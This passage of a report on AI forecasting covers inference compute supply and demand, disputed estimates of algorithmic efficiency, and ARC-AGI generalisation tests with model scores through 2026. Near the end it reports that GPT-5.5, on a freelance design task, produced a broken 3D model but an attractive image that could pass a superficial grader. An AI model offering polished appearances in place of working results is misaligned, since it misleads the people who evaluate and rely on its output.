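They then corrected the theory using 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design. The best fit had chips reaching 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per step. This lowered the estimate for a GB200 rack from over 600,000 output tokens a second to 400,000. For all the chips together, they estimated 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts and 500 million with 128,000-token prompts.

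Demand is harder to measure, so Epoch AI used several rough indicators.

| Source of demand | Output tokens a second |
|---|---|
| Google, across all its products | 130 million |
| All providers | 560 million |
| All software engineers who use AI daily, at Meta's average use | 200 million |
| The same engineers, at Apple's spending limit | 4 billion |

The first two rows are converted from reported totals, assuming eight input tokens per output token. The last two are based on the assumption that 47% of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers use AI daily. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, and Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day.

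Epoch AI expects supply to grow 3.4x a year, in line with computing capacity, the slower-growing of computing and bandwidth. The token totals for Google and for all providers have each grown about 10x a year. If both rates continue, the time until demand catches up is:

years to shortage = log(supply / demand) / log(demand growth / supply growth)

With short prompts, supply is about 36 times the demand on all providers. That surplus would last 3.3 years, or 4.6 years if supply grew 4.6x a year, as in Li's estimate for agents. It would last about nine years if demand grew 5x a year and supply 3.4x. With 128,000-token prompts and engineers spending at Apple's limit, demand is already eight times supply. So the assumed length and type of request can matter more than how fast supply or demand grows.

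However, the eightfold shortage is an overestimate. The estimate of engineers' demand assumes 25 input tokens per output token, while the supply estimate assumes 128. At 128 to one, the same spending buys far fewer output tokens, so the shortage is closer to twofold. Apple's figure is also a limit for some engineers, and few companies are likely to match it.

The supply estimate leaves out 60% of the world's AI computing power, which lowers it, but it also assumes that every included chip serves users, which raises it. If other companies use about half their compute for research, as OpenAI did in 2025, the two errors roughly cancel.

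Basing the estimate on Kimi K2.6 probably overstates the supply of tokens, because the same chips would produce fewer tokens from a larger model. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6, and Epoch AI guesses that it is significantly larger.

The correction for real-world performance is also uncertain. Without it, the theoretical model overestimated measured speeds fivefold on average, yet the correction lowers the rack's estimated output by only about a third. Epoch AI says this is because the model's error shrinks at high throughput. But the largest tests used systems much smaller than a 72-chip rack, so the figure of 400,000 tokens a second is an extrapolation.

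Treating every request as a single exchange has the opposite effect and lowers the estimate. An agent sends a new request after each step, and most of the context is the same as before. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), writing for SemiAnalysis, report that coding agents can take over 95% of their context from the cache. The chips then have to process less than a twentieth of each prompt, so the supply for long contexts may be much larger than Epoch AI calculated. However, the provider has to store the cache between steps, which takes up more memory.

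Better software can also raise supply without new chips. According to doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026), the company's optimisation system tripled the peak output of a DeepSeek model on B200s compared with vLLM, a widely used serving program. A lab that has already tuned its own software would gain less.

Most of these uncertainties affect when a shortage comes and for whom. Anthropic has already cut usage limits at peak hours, so at least one lab has been short of capacity. That doesn't show a worldwide shortage, because the leading labs have only part of the world's computing power. The case for a shortage is strongest for the largest models on long tasks. A shortage would raise prices for those, and everyday users would switch to smaller models, which Epoch AI expects to catch up quickly with today's best. The number of AI workers the chips could support also depends heavily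 on model size. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents, which assumes cheap models.

### When chip designs diverge

Forecasters often use FLOP/s, bandwidth or electric power as a proxy for how much AI the world can run. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an earlier series on compute and forecasting, points out a weakness of FLOP/s, which is that datasheets give only peak performance. A proxy can still track growth if all chips have similar designs, because its error stays about the same from year to year. But companies are building more varied chips, so the error is becoming less stable.

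*The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight kinds of AI chip. One of them, made by Groq, has about a tenth of the H100's peak FLOP/s. It keeps its data in fast memory on the chip itself, so it spends less time waiting for data, and it ran some small operations up to 300 times faster than the H100. But on-chip memory holds little. Depending on the design, a 70-billion-parameter model needs from 2 to 576 chips, which have to exchange data. In a theoretical comparison, Groq's chip was among the best for decoding assuming that communication between chips took no time, but not under realistic assumptions.

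Groq's chip has no HBM, and Cerebras's doesn't use HBM as its working memory, so neither adds to total HBM bandwidth, however many tokens it produces.

Even closely related Nvidia systems can differ far more in performance than their specifications suggest. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* calculates from arithmetic speed, bandwidth and cost that the newer GB300 rack should deliver at most 1.25 times the performance per dollar of the GB200. In tests on a large DeepSeek model, it delivered up to 2.31 times as much. The GB300 has about 50% more memory per chip, which let the rack use a more efficient arrangement of the model that didn't fit on the GB200.

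The speed of the links between chips also affects how much AI can be run. According to a summary of SemiAnalysis tests posted on the forum SemiWiki, Blackwell racks achieve up to about 100 times the throughput of a strong H100 system at high speeds per user. A Blackwell B200 chip has only 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. The summary attributes the racks' advantage to the fast connections among their 72 chips.

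Power is an appealing measure because outsiders can often observe it, but the same number of megawatts can support very different amounts of work. According to Golden and colleagues, a Cerebras system needs 0.54 times as much power as H100s with the same peak FLOP/s. During decoding, Cerebras, SambaNova and AMD chips drew 75–100% of their rated power, while Nvidia chips drew 45–60%. Some of the hardware was old, including first-generation Gaudi chips, so the exact ratios may not apply to current hardware.

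A better measure would start from the work that users want done. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* lists what such a test should measure, including how many agent sessions a system can run at once, how long each waits for its first token and how much a million tokens cost. SemiAnalysis' AgentX benchmark uses records of real coding sessions from volunteers. *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* explains that the published records omit the prompts and code but keep the length and timing of each request and the amount of context it reuses. Artificial Analysis' *All articles* describes a similar benchmark that counts how many agents a system can run per megawatt while meeting set speed targets.

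In one AgentX comparison, Amazon's Trainium3 was 4% ahead of Nvidia's GB300 and delivered up to 2.28 times as much per dollar, but the GB300 began answering sooner (EconoTimes, *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark*, 2026). A customer who needs quick replies could reasonably prefer the GB300, while one who runs agents overnight could prefer the Trainium3.

To forecast with such a benchmark, researchers would have to repeat it for years on the same workload and combine the results with chip sales. They would also need to rerun it on old chips with new software, or they might mistake a software gain like doubleAI's for better hardware. A fixed workload could also become outdated, because agents in 2028 may use much longer contexts than the coding sessions recorded in 2026.

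## Algorithmic efficiency and why its rate is disputed

The growth of algorithmic efficiency, gS in the formula, is much harder to measure than the growth of training compute, because labs don't retrain a leading model with last year's methods to see how much compute the newer methods saved. Researchers have to infer the saving, and their central estimates range from under 2x a year to more than 10x.

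### The compute-equivalent gain

Researchers express the saving as a compute-equivalent gain. If an old method reaches some level of performance with compute C, and a new method reaches the same level with C/f, the gain is f. For example, if the old method needs 10^22 FLOP and the new one needs 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, the gain is 4.

Researchers can estimate f by fitting a statistical model to data on past models, to separate the effect of newer methods from the effect of more compute. They can also run experiments, such as ablations, in which they remove one component from a model, train it again and measure how much more compute it needs to perform as well. The data on past models covers large training runs, but those models differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to isolate a single cause. Experiments can do this, but researchers outside the labs can usually afford them only on small models.

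Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained published image-recognition designs until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 model. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a gain of about 1.7x a year, because it needed 22 times fewer passes over the training images and half as much arithmetic per pass. Even this simple measure depends on when AlexNet's training is counted as finished. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and using that earlier point would have given a gain of 30x instead of 44x.

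For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used data on 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, which predicts a model's loss (its error in predicting text) from its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Ho and colleagues then let each parameter and each token count for more every year, and found the yearly increase that best fitted the data. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.8x a year, which is the source of the common figure of about 3x. Extrapolating this rate from 2014 to 2023 implies a total gain of around 22,000x, although they caution that they never observed a gain of even 10,000x in their data.

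The fit assumes that all labs have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that methods differ between labs, and that labs consider how good their methods are when choosing how much compute and data to use. If labs with weaker methods compensate by using more data, large datasets will seem to help little, and the fit will overestimate how much of the improvement came from better methods.

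There is some evidence of this. Experiments that hold methods fixed give an exponent β of about 0.37, but the fit to past models gives about 0.04. Whitfill concludes, as a first pass, that the rate may be overstated about ninefold on a logarithmic scale, which would turn 3x a year into 1.13x. The bias could also run the other way if the labs with the most data have the best methods. In Whitfill's simulations, true growth of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of the bias.

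### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which inventions produced the 22,000x gain. They began with ablations on a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They changed one component at a time, such as the procedure that adjusts the parameters or the way the model keeps track of word order. Most changes made less than a 2x difference to efficiency.

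The gains also overlapped. Going from an LSTM, the older design that Transformers replaced, to a modern Transformer with all the changes gave 7.9x, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7x. The experiments didn't test three other changes: better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Including published estimates for these raises the total to 76x, which still leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

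Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size and fitted a curve to each:

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can get below. The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage depends on the target loss. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute with a target of 3.4 above the minimum, and 29 times as much with a target of 2.5. At the compute budgets of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, the gap is about 77 times. Setting the two curves equal shows that the gain is proportional to C^0.28, where C is compute, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

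Most later changes to the Transformer seem to give a roughly constant gain rather than one that grows with scale, since a version with 2017-style components improved with scale almost as fast as a modern one.

The exception is a change in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. Under Kaplan scaling, an influential rule from 2020, developers put most additional compute into larger models. In 2022 the Chinchilla study found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. Following the older rule wastes little compute in small training runs but a lot in large ones.

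To estimate the total gain, Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the 2023 value on the compute trend for notable models. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributes 352x, Chinchilla scaling 3.7x and everything else 2.6x, which multiply to about 3,360x. The first two make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total gain equals 2.1x a year over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023, while a gain of 22,000x over the same period would equal 2.5x a year. For a model trained with 10^16 FLOP, the total could be as low as 20x.

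These totals rest on very small models, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and on an extrapolation across four to five orders of magnitude of compute. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would range from 485x to 35,860x. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap, since few researchers have studied how to scale them. The same two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the exponents, so the estimate of their share is more robust than the total.

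### Why the reference method matters

When an algorithm's efficiency gain grows with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method it is compared with. Suppose method B has an efficiency advantage over an older method A that doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, and method C is a version of B that is twice as efficient at every scale. A lab adopts C and then increases its training compute tenfold every year, changing nothing else. Its efficiency advantage doubles every year when measured against A but stays at twofold when measured against B.

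| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over A | Gain over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^22 | 20x | 2x |
| 2 | 10^23 | 40x | 2x |
| 3 | 10^24 | 80x | 2x |
| 4 | 10^25 | 160x | 2x |

The lab's efficiency doubles every year when measured against A but doesn't improve after the first year when measured against B. Both measurements are correct, although the lab has invented nothing since it adopted C. Gundlach and colleagues find the same pattern with real designs. The efficiency of mixture-of-experts Transformers grows about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs and 0% when measured against ordinary Transformers.

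A forecaster who starts from today's training runs needs the rate of efficiency improvement relative to today's methods. A rate measured against LSTMs could stay high for years without being any guide to how quickly new methods improve on today's.

### What slower compute growth would do

If gains from better algorithms depend on scale, a forecaster can't extrapolate compute and algorithms separately. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* linked the two because labs with less compute can run fewer experiments and so make fewer discoveries. Scale dependence would add a second link, because those labs would also benefit less from discoveries they have already made.

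In the earlier example, the next stage is three orders of magnitude away, compute grows 5x a year and efficiency grows 3x. If efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, growth in compute contributes a factor of 1.62 to the yearly efficiency gain, and improvements that work at any scale contribute the remaining factor of 1.85. If compute growth then falls to 2x a year, the first factor drops to 1.23 and efficiency grows only 2.3x a year. The next stage is then 4.6 years away, compared with 3.9 if efficiency had kept growing 3x. If compute stopped growing, the next stage would be 11 years away instead of 6.

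*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which ability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms then help only if there is enough compute to exploit them. If compute stops growing, ability can never exceed T^2, however good the algorithms become. The paper calls the evidence against the usual formula, A × T, conclusive. That seems too strong for a result extrapolated from small models.

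Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how much slower past progress would have been with fixed compute. It uses an earlier version of the results from Gundlach and colleagues, in which algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400x between 2017 and 2025. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been 155x, and efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of the 155x comes from the switch to Transformers.

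Past progress in algorithmic efficiency may be a poor guide to progress at a fixed but much larger amount of compute. Forethought points out that larger training runs may make new kinds of improvement possible, so researchers working at 10^32 FLOP might find many methods that don't help at 10^27. Mixture-of-experts designs may be a present-day example. Gundlach and colleagues treat their efficiency gain as a constant 2x, but one study estimated a gain of 7x at 10^22 FLOP and another estimated 20x at 10^20, and in both, the gain grew with compute.

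Scale dependence also can't explain why models kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute. Epoch AI considers better data a more likely explanation.

### Estimates from benchmark scores

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, but forecasters care more about what it can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into one ability score for each of 179 models, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that:

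ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, which averaged 0.168, comes from comparing models of different sizes within a single Llama family from Meta, all built with the same methods. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

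This estimate depends heavily on k. The first two Llama generations give 4x to 5x a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20x, and the researchers don't know why. Including statistical error widens the range to 1x to 50x. The researchers also assumed that gains don't depend on scale, because they had too little data to test whether they do.

### Leaders and followers

A simpler method fixes a level of ability and measures how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. This mostly measures how fast followers catch up, because the first model to reach a level is usually a leading model and later ones imitate it with less compute. Scher (2025), whose work Epoch AI summarises, got a median of 16x a year from this method. The method can also produce absurd results. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the training compute, and at that rate the gain over a full year would be 5^12, or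 about 240 million.

The estimated rate also depends on the accuracy level chosen. For image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months.

Followers can improve by distilling a better model, but a leader can't use distillation to go beyond its own best model. The catch-up rate is therefore the right one for forecasting when many developers will have an ability that one lab has today. Forecasting when anyone will first have a new ability requires the rate for leading models, which is slower and less certain.

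### Falling prices

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the cost of reaching a given benchmark score between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the price per token, so a reasoning model with cheap tokens but long answers didn't look cheaper than it was. For the best-value models, the cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

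Part of that came from competition and cheaper hardware. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at open-weight models, which sell at thin margins because any company can run them. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left about 3x a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates the same rate at 3.22x, with a 90% range of 1.5x to 6.8x, and notes that this figure agrees with the rate for training.

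The agreement may be a coincidence, because prices reflect the efficiency of inference. A lab can lower running costs by spending more on training a small model or by distilling a large model into it. Prices then fall while the compute used to create the model rises, so a price trend can't simply replace gS. Even as tokens became cheaper, the cost of running leading models on these benchmarks rose 3x to 18x a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer.

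### Data and post-training

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argued that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data, though he thought algorithms had recently begun to contribute more. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested this by crossing model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. In runs of 10^19 FLOP, newer data gave a 12x gain and newer designs gave 3.7x.

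Switching both gave only 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. The separate gains multiply to 44x, so they overlap here too. Patel and Han give several reasons why their rate is below 3x, including that their models may have been too small to benefit from some designs and that the test questions were fairly easy.

The data result may not apply to leading models either. Small models benefit from careful filtering because they can absorb little, whereas a large model may do better with more text of lower quality. Filtering also selects from a limited stock of web pages, so gains from data could slow unless synthetic data or paid experts, which the experiment didn't cover, add to that stock.

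Most of these estimates leave out much of post-training. Early reasoning methods brought a roughly tenfold saving in a single jump, which Epoch AI's *AI software progress* compares to the gain from the Transformer. Labs publish too little about post-training compute for outsiders to estimate a yearly rate of improvement. Epoch AI's guess of 10x a year for all training is higher than most pretraining estimates partly because it allows for post-training.

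### Byrnes's accounting and the replies

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that learning algorithms have improved by less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year, apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling. He allows up to 3x for mixture-of-experts designs, 1.5x for the other components in the ablations and 2x for tricks the ablations didn't cover, which multiply to 9x. He counts better data, longer contexts and reinforcement learning separately.

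Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was growing about 4x a year. At that rate it would grow about 16,000x in seven years. Byrnes finds that impossible to believe, though he says he has never trained a language model. He suspects double counting. For example, a lab might add chips, see its utilisation drop from 60% to 40%, and have its engineers bring it back to 60%. The lab may call that a 1.5x algorithmic gain, but an outsider has already counted it as growth in compute. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so such work can't produce exponential growth for long.

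As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 from 2019. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold drop in seven years. He suggests that hardware accounts for 6x, learning algorithms for 5x, better use of chips for 2.5x and data for 8x. Excluding hardware gains, the improvement is 100x, or 1.9x a year. The split is guesswork, but the total shows that costs can fall quickly even if learning algorithms improve slowly.

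One reader objected that the ablations hadn't covered more than a dozen methods from recent Chinese models, including an optimiser that the reader credited with a gain of about 2x. A co-author of the ablation study replied that these methods came after the period it covered, 2012 to mid-2023. The study is therefore weak evidence about the current rate. Another reader pointed out that Amodei was describing progress in 2025, not over the previous seven years. Byrnes answered that he would be surprised if progress were much faster now than in 2020, when easy improvements should have been more plentiful.

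A third objection was that the fit to past models should have found no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, since it includes many models from after 2018, trained at different dates with different amounts of compute. This is right in principle, but the objector conceded that date and compute rise together so closely in the data that the results are very noisy. Anson Ho, who led the original study, has since accepted that scaling up a few inventions could account for much of the progress it measured.

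How much these disagreements shift a forecast date depends on how fast compute grows. The table applies some of the rates to a threshold three orders of magnitude away.

| Source of the rate | Efficiency growth a year | Years if compute grows 5x | Years if compute grows 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, learning algorithms only | 1.3x | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| Patel and Han, small experiments | 1.57x | 3.4 | 6.0 |
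| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated experiments | 2.1x | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, loss of past models | 2.8x | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Ho and colleagues, benchmark scores | 6x | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Epoch AI, guess for all training | 10x | 1.8 | 2.3 |

The lowest and highest rates give dates about two years apart if compute grows 5x a year, and almost five years apart if it grows 2x. The last column assumes that efficiency keeps growing at the same rate when compute slows down, so if any gains depend on scale, those dates would be even later.

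## Tests of generalisation as evidence that a stage has been reached

Compute and algorithmic efficiency help forecasters predict when a model of a given ability will arrive, but finding out whether it has arrived requires testing. Ordinary benchmarks test models on familiar kinds of problems, such as exam questions, and a model may do well because its training included thousands of similar ones. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the model could take over unfamiliar work. A generalisation test must use problems unlike those in training, so its designers must control what could have been included in the model's training data.

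The best-known tests of this kind are the ARC-AGI series. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first in 2019 and defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the series and defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that definition, a system is not AGI, however much it knows, if it needs special training to solve puzzles that ordinary people solve at first sight.

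### How the tests work

In an ARC-AGI-2 task, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, and earns credit only if the whole grid is right. The rules use simple ideas such as objects and symmetry, so they require no schooling. The designers aimed to make every task unique, easy for humans and hard for AI, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). People need about five minutes per task, ten times as long as on ARC-AGI-1, because the rules combine several steps. ARC Prize bases official scores on tasks it keeps private.

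ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple video games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games that each appear on a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and accept at most seven kinds of action. Players aren't told the rules or the goal. They have to work out both by exploring, then plan how to win, over several levels that build on one another. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, which are harder and mostly work differently from the public games.

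The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public. Ten people attempted each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished it. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, and a typical person might not be able to solve them all.

The score depends on the number of actions as well as on success:

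level score = (human actions / AI actions)^2

The human baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who finished the level. An AI that needs twice as many actions gets a quarter of the credit. ARC Prize caps the score for very efficient play, gives later levels more weight and averages the results over all the games.

An AI could therefore score about 70% by finishing every level with 19% more actions than the human, or by matching the human in seven games out of ten and failing the other three from the start, so the score is not the share of games won. Very low scores are easier to interpret. ARC Prize stops an attempt at five times the usual human number of actions, and a level finished at that limit still earns about 4%, so a model that scores under 1% has hardly got past the first levels.

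### From under 1% to 100%

OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% by November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

Models took even less time to master ARC-AGI-3. The table shows results on the private games. The standard setup is the same for every company, while the adapted setup uses features of each company's own software.

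| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

The May result comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the September results from its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The 79% for Fable 5.2 comes from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports a slightly higher 81.2% from the foundation's December results.

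These scores would have given a forecaster little warning. In May the newest models did no better than those of March, but four months later Astra had an almost perfect score. If training compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x, effective compute grew only about 3.3x, or half an order of magnitude, between the test's launch in March and Astra's result in September. Compute-based forecasts usually cover a much wider range of compute than models needed to go from the bottom of this test to the top.

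### What changed outside the tests

ARC-AGI-1 has the best record as a signal of wider change. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, the best models took four years to go from 0% to 5%, and then o3 scored 75.7% at the end of 2024. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper credits the test with identifying the arrival of reasoning models, which made coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex widely useful over the following year. But o3 had trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and ARC Prize is judging its own test in hindsight. One success also can't establish how long adoption usually lags behind a score.

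While ARC-AGI-2 scores were rising, AI improved at paid work. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, worth $144,000 in total. Human judges compare the AI's work with a professional's. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index launched and on 16.1% eight months later. The index still measures ability, because it doesn't show how much work clients give to AI.

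It is too early to look for effects of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result in economic statistics, because the result came only four weeks before the end of the third quarter. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman said at the launch that AGI was here. However, OpenAI's definition of AGI concerns economic work, and the company published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional tasks, according to EconoTimes (2026).

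Faisal writes that the ARC Prize team linked the year's results to advances in mathematics, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with Claude. The team argues that such proofs use the same abilities as the games in ARC-AGI-3, including planning and exploration. But GPT-5.6 Sol had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem, when it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so a model could do original mathematics without passing the test.

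### One scale for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, so it depends less on any single one. It uses the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues, which resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different exams. Each model has an ability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s, which determines how sharply scores rise with ability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results, using this curve:

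expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. A strong model and a weak one with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that were tested on both sets of benchmarks.

Epoch AI finds that the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The size of a point is arbitrary, so a 14-point rise doesn't show how much closer models are to a given stage. To use the index to judge whether a stage has been reached, a forecaster would have to determine separately which score corresponds to that stage.

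The curve helps explain how a benchmark can quickly go from hard to nearly solved while ability rises at a steady rate. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.3, a model whose ability is 7 points below the benchmark's difficulty scores 11%, and one 7 points above it scores 89%. At 14 points a year, the leading models cover that distance in a year. If the slope is 0.1, the same progress takes them only from 33% to 67%. Steady progress could explain the jump on ARC-AGI-3 from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September only if the curve were extremely steep, and ARC Prize considers Astra a step change in ability.

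Epoch AI revised the index in November 2026 to use a Bayesian model, which its *Publications* page describes as giving better-justified estimates of uncertainty. But each AI model still has only one overall score, so a model that is excellent at coding and poor at writing can have the same ECI as one with the opposite strengths.

The choice of benchmarks adds to the problem. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that most benchmarks consist of well-defined, self-contained tasks with answers that are easy to check. At work, tasks depend on other people, goals change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Time horizons, which measure the length of task an AI can finish, have the same weakness.

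According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, reasoning models do best in fields where they already have enough knowledge and where a computer can check their answers exactly, because developers can then train them on the correct answers. Benchmarks are also easiest to build in those fields, so an average over benchmarks will tend to overstate what AI can do in others.

### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI has also tested models on the work of its own staff. Its *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposed choosing tasks that people regularly do at work, having AI attempt them, and repeating the exercise as models improve. In *Can AI automate Epoch?* (October 2026), Epoch AI's Kelly Hong found that leading models handled well-defined tasks reliably but failed at more open-ended ones.

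Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* followed in November with a larger comparison. Six models attempted tasks drawn from Epoch's work, and people graded the results against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of the ECI.

Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data center. On research tasks, however, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, so asking a model to review itself may not reveal these weaknesses.

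Fable 5.2 may save an employer little time, even though its average of about 82% sounds close to employee level. Someone still has to find and correct the faults in a report before the employer can use it, and that could take almost as long as writing the report. Randomised trials measure the time saved more directly.

Epoch's test is small and covers the work of one research organisation, whose standards may be unusually high, so it can't show what share of the world's jobs AI could do. But it is good evidence against using the ECI alone to decide whether AI can replace staff, because the index did not distinguish two models that differed considerably in how well they did the work Epoch wanted.

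Hand grading is expensive but has so far been hard to replace. In one Remote Labor Index project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom. It built a misshapen 3D model but also made an attractive picture of the room with an image generator, and a grader who looked only at the picture would have passed the work. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows the two side by side.

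### Training towards the test

Every ARC task is unique, so a model can't memorise the answers, but it can still learn the type of task. A lab can have a model invent new grid puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, and then train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, a private task may no longer be very unfamiliar to the model. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that something like this may have happened with the first two tests, whether or not the labs intended it.

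The foundation's evidence comes from its check of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation gave the model the grids as numbers, in a prompt that didn't mention ARC or any colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. This strongly suggests that its training included ARC data. It doesn't show how much that data raised the model's score, since knowing the colours doesn't solve a puzzle.

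Narrow systems give a better reason to doubt that a high ARC-AGI-2 score requires general ability. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69%. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program without a neural network that scored 13.33% on the public tasks. Both scores are far above o3's 3%, although o3 could do many things these systems can't. The systems were tested on different sets of tasks, so the exact gaps mean little.

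Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, got much higher scores from an open language model, with 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. This took extensive engineering for the two tests, including compressing the model to fit on limited hardware and training it further on its own attempts. Frieder found no single component that explained the results. Such a score therefore reflects the engineer's ability as well as the model's.

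For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation kept most of the games private, made them unlike the public ones and barred specially prepared systems from its official leaderboard. It can enforce the ban for the software it runs, but it can't inspect a lab's training data. Before Astra's result, labs had more than five months to train on games that resemble the public ones, and outsiders can't check whether any did.

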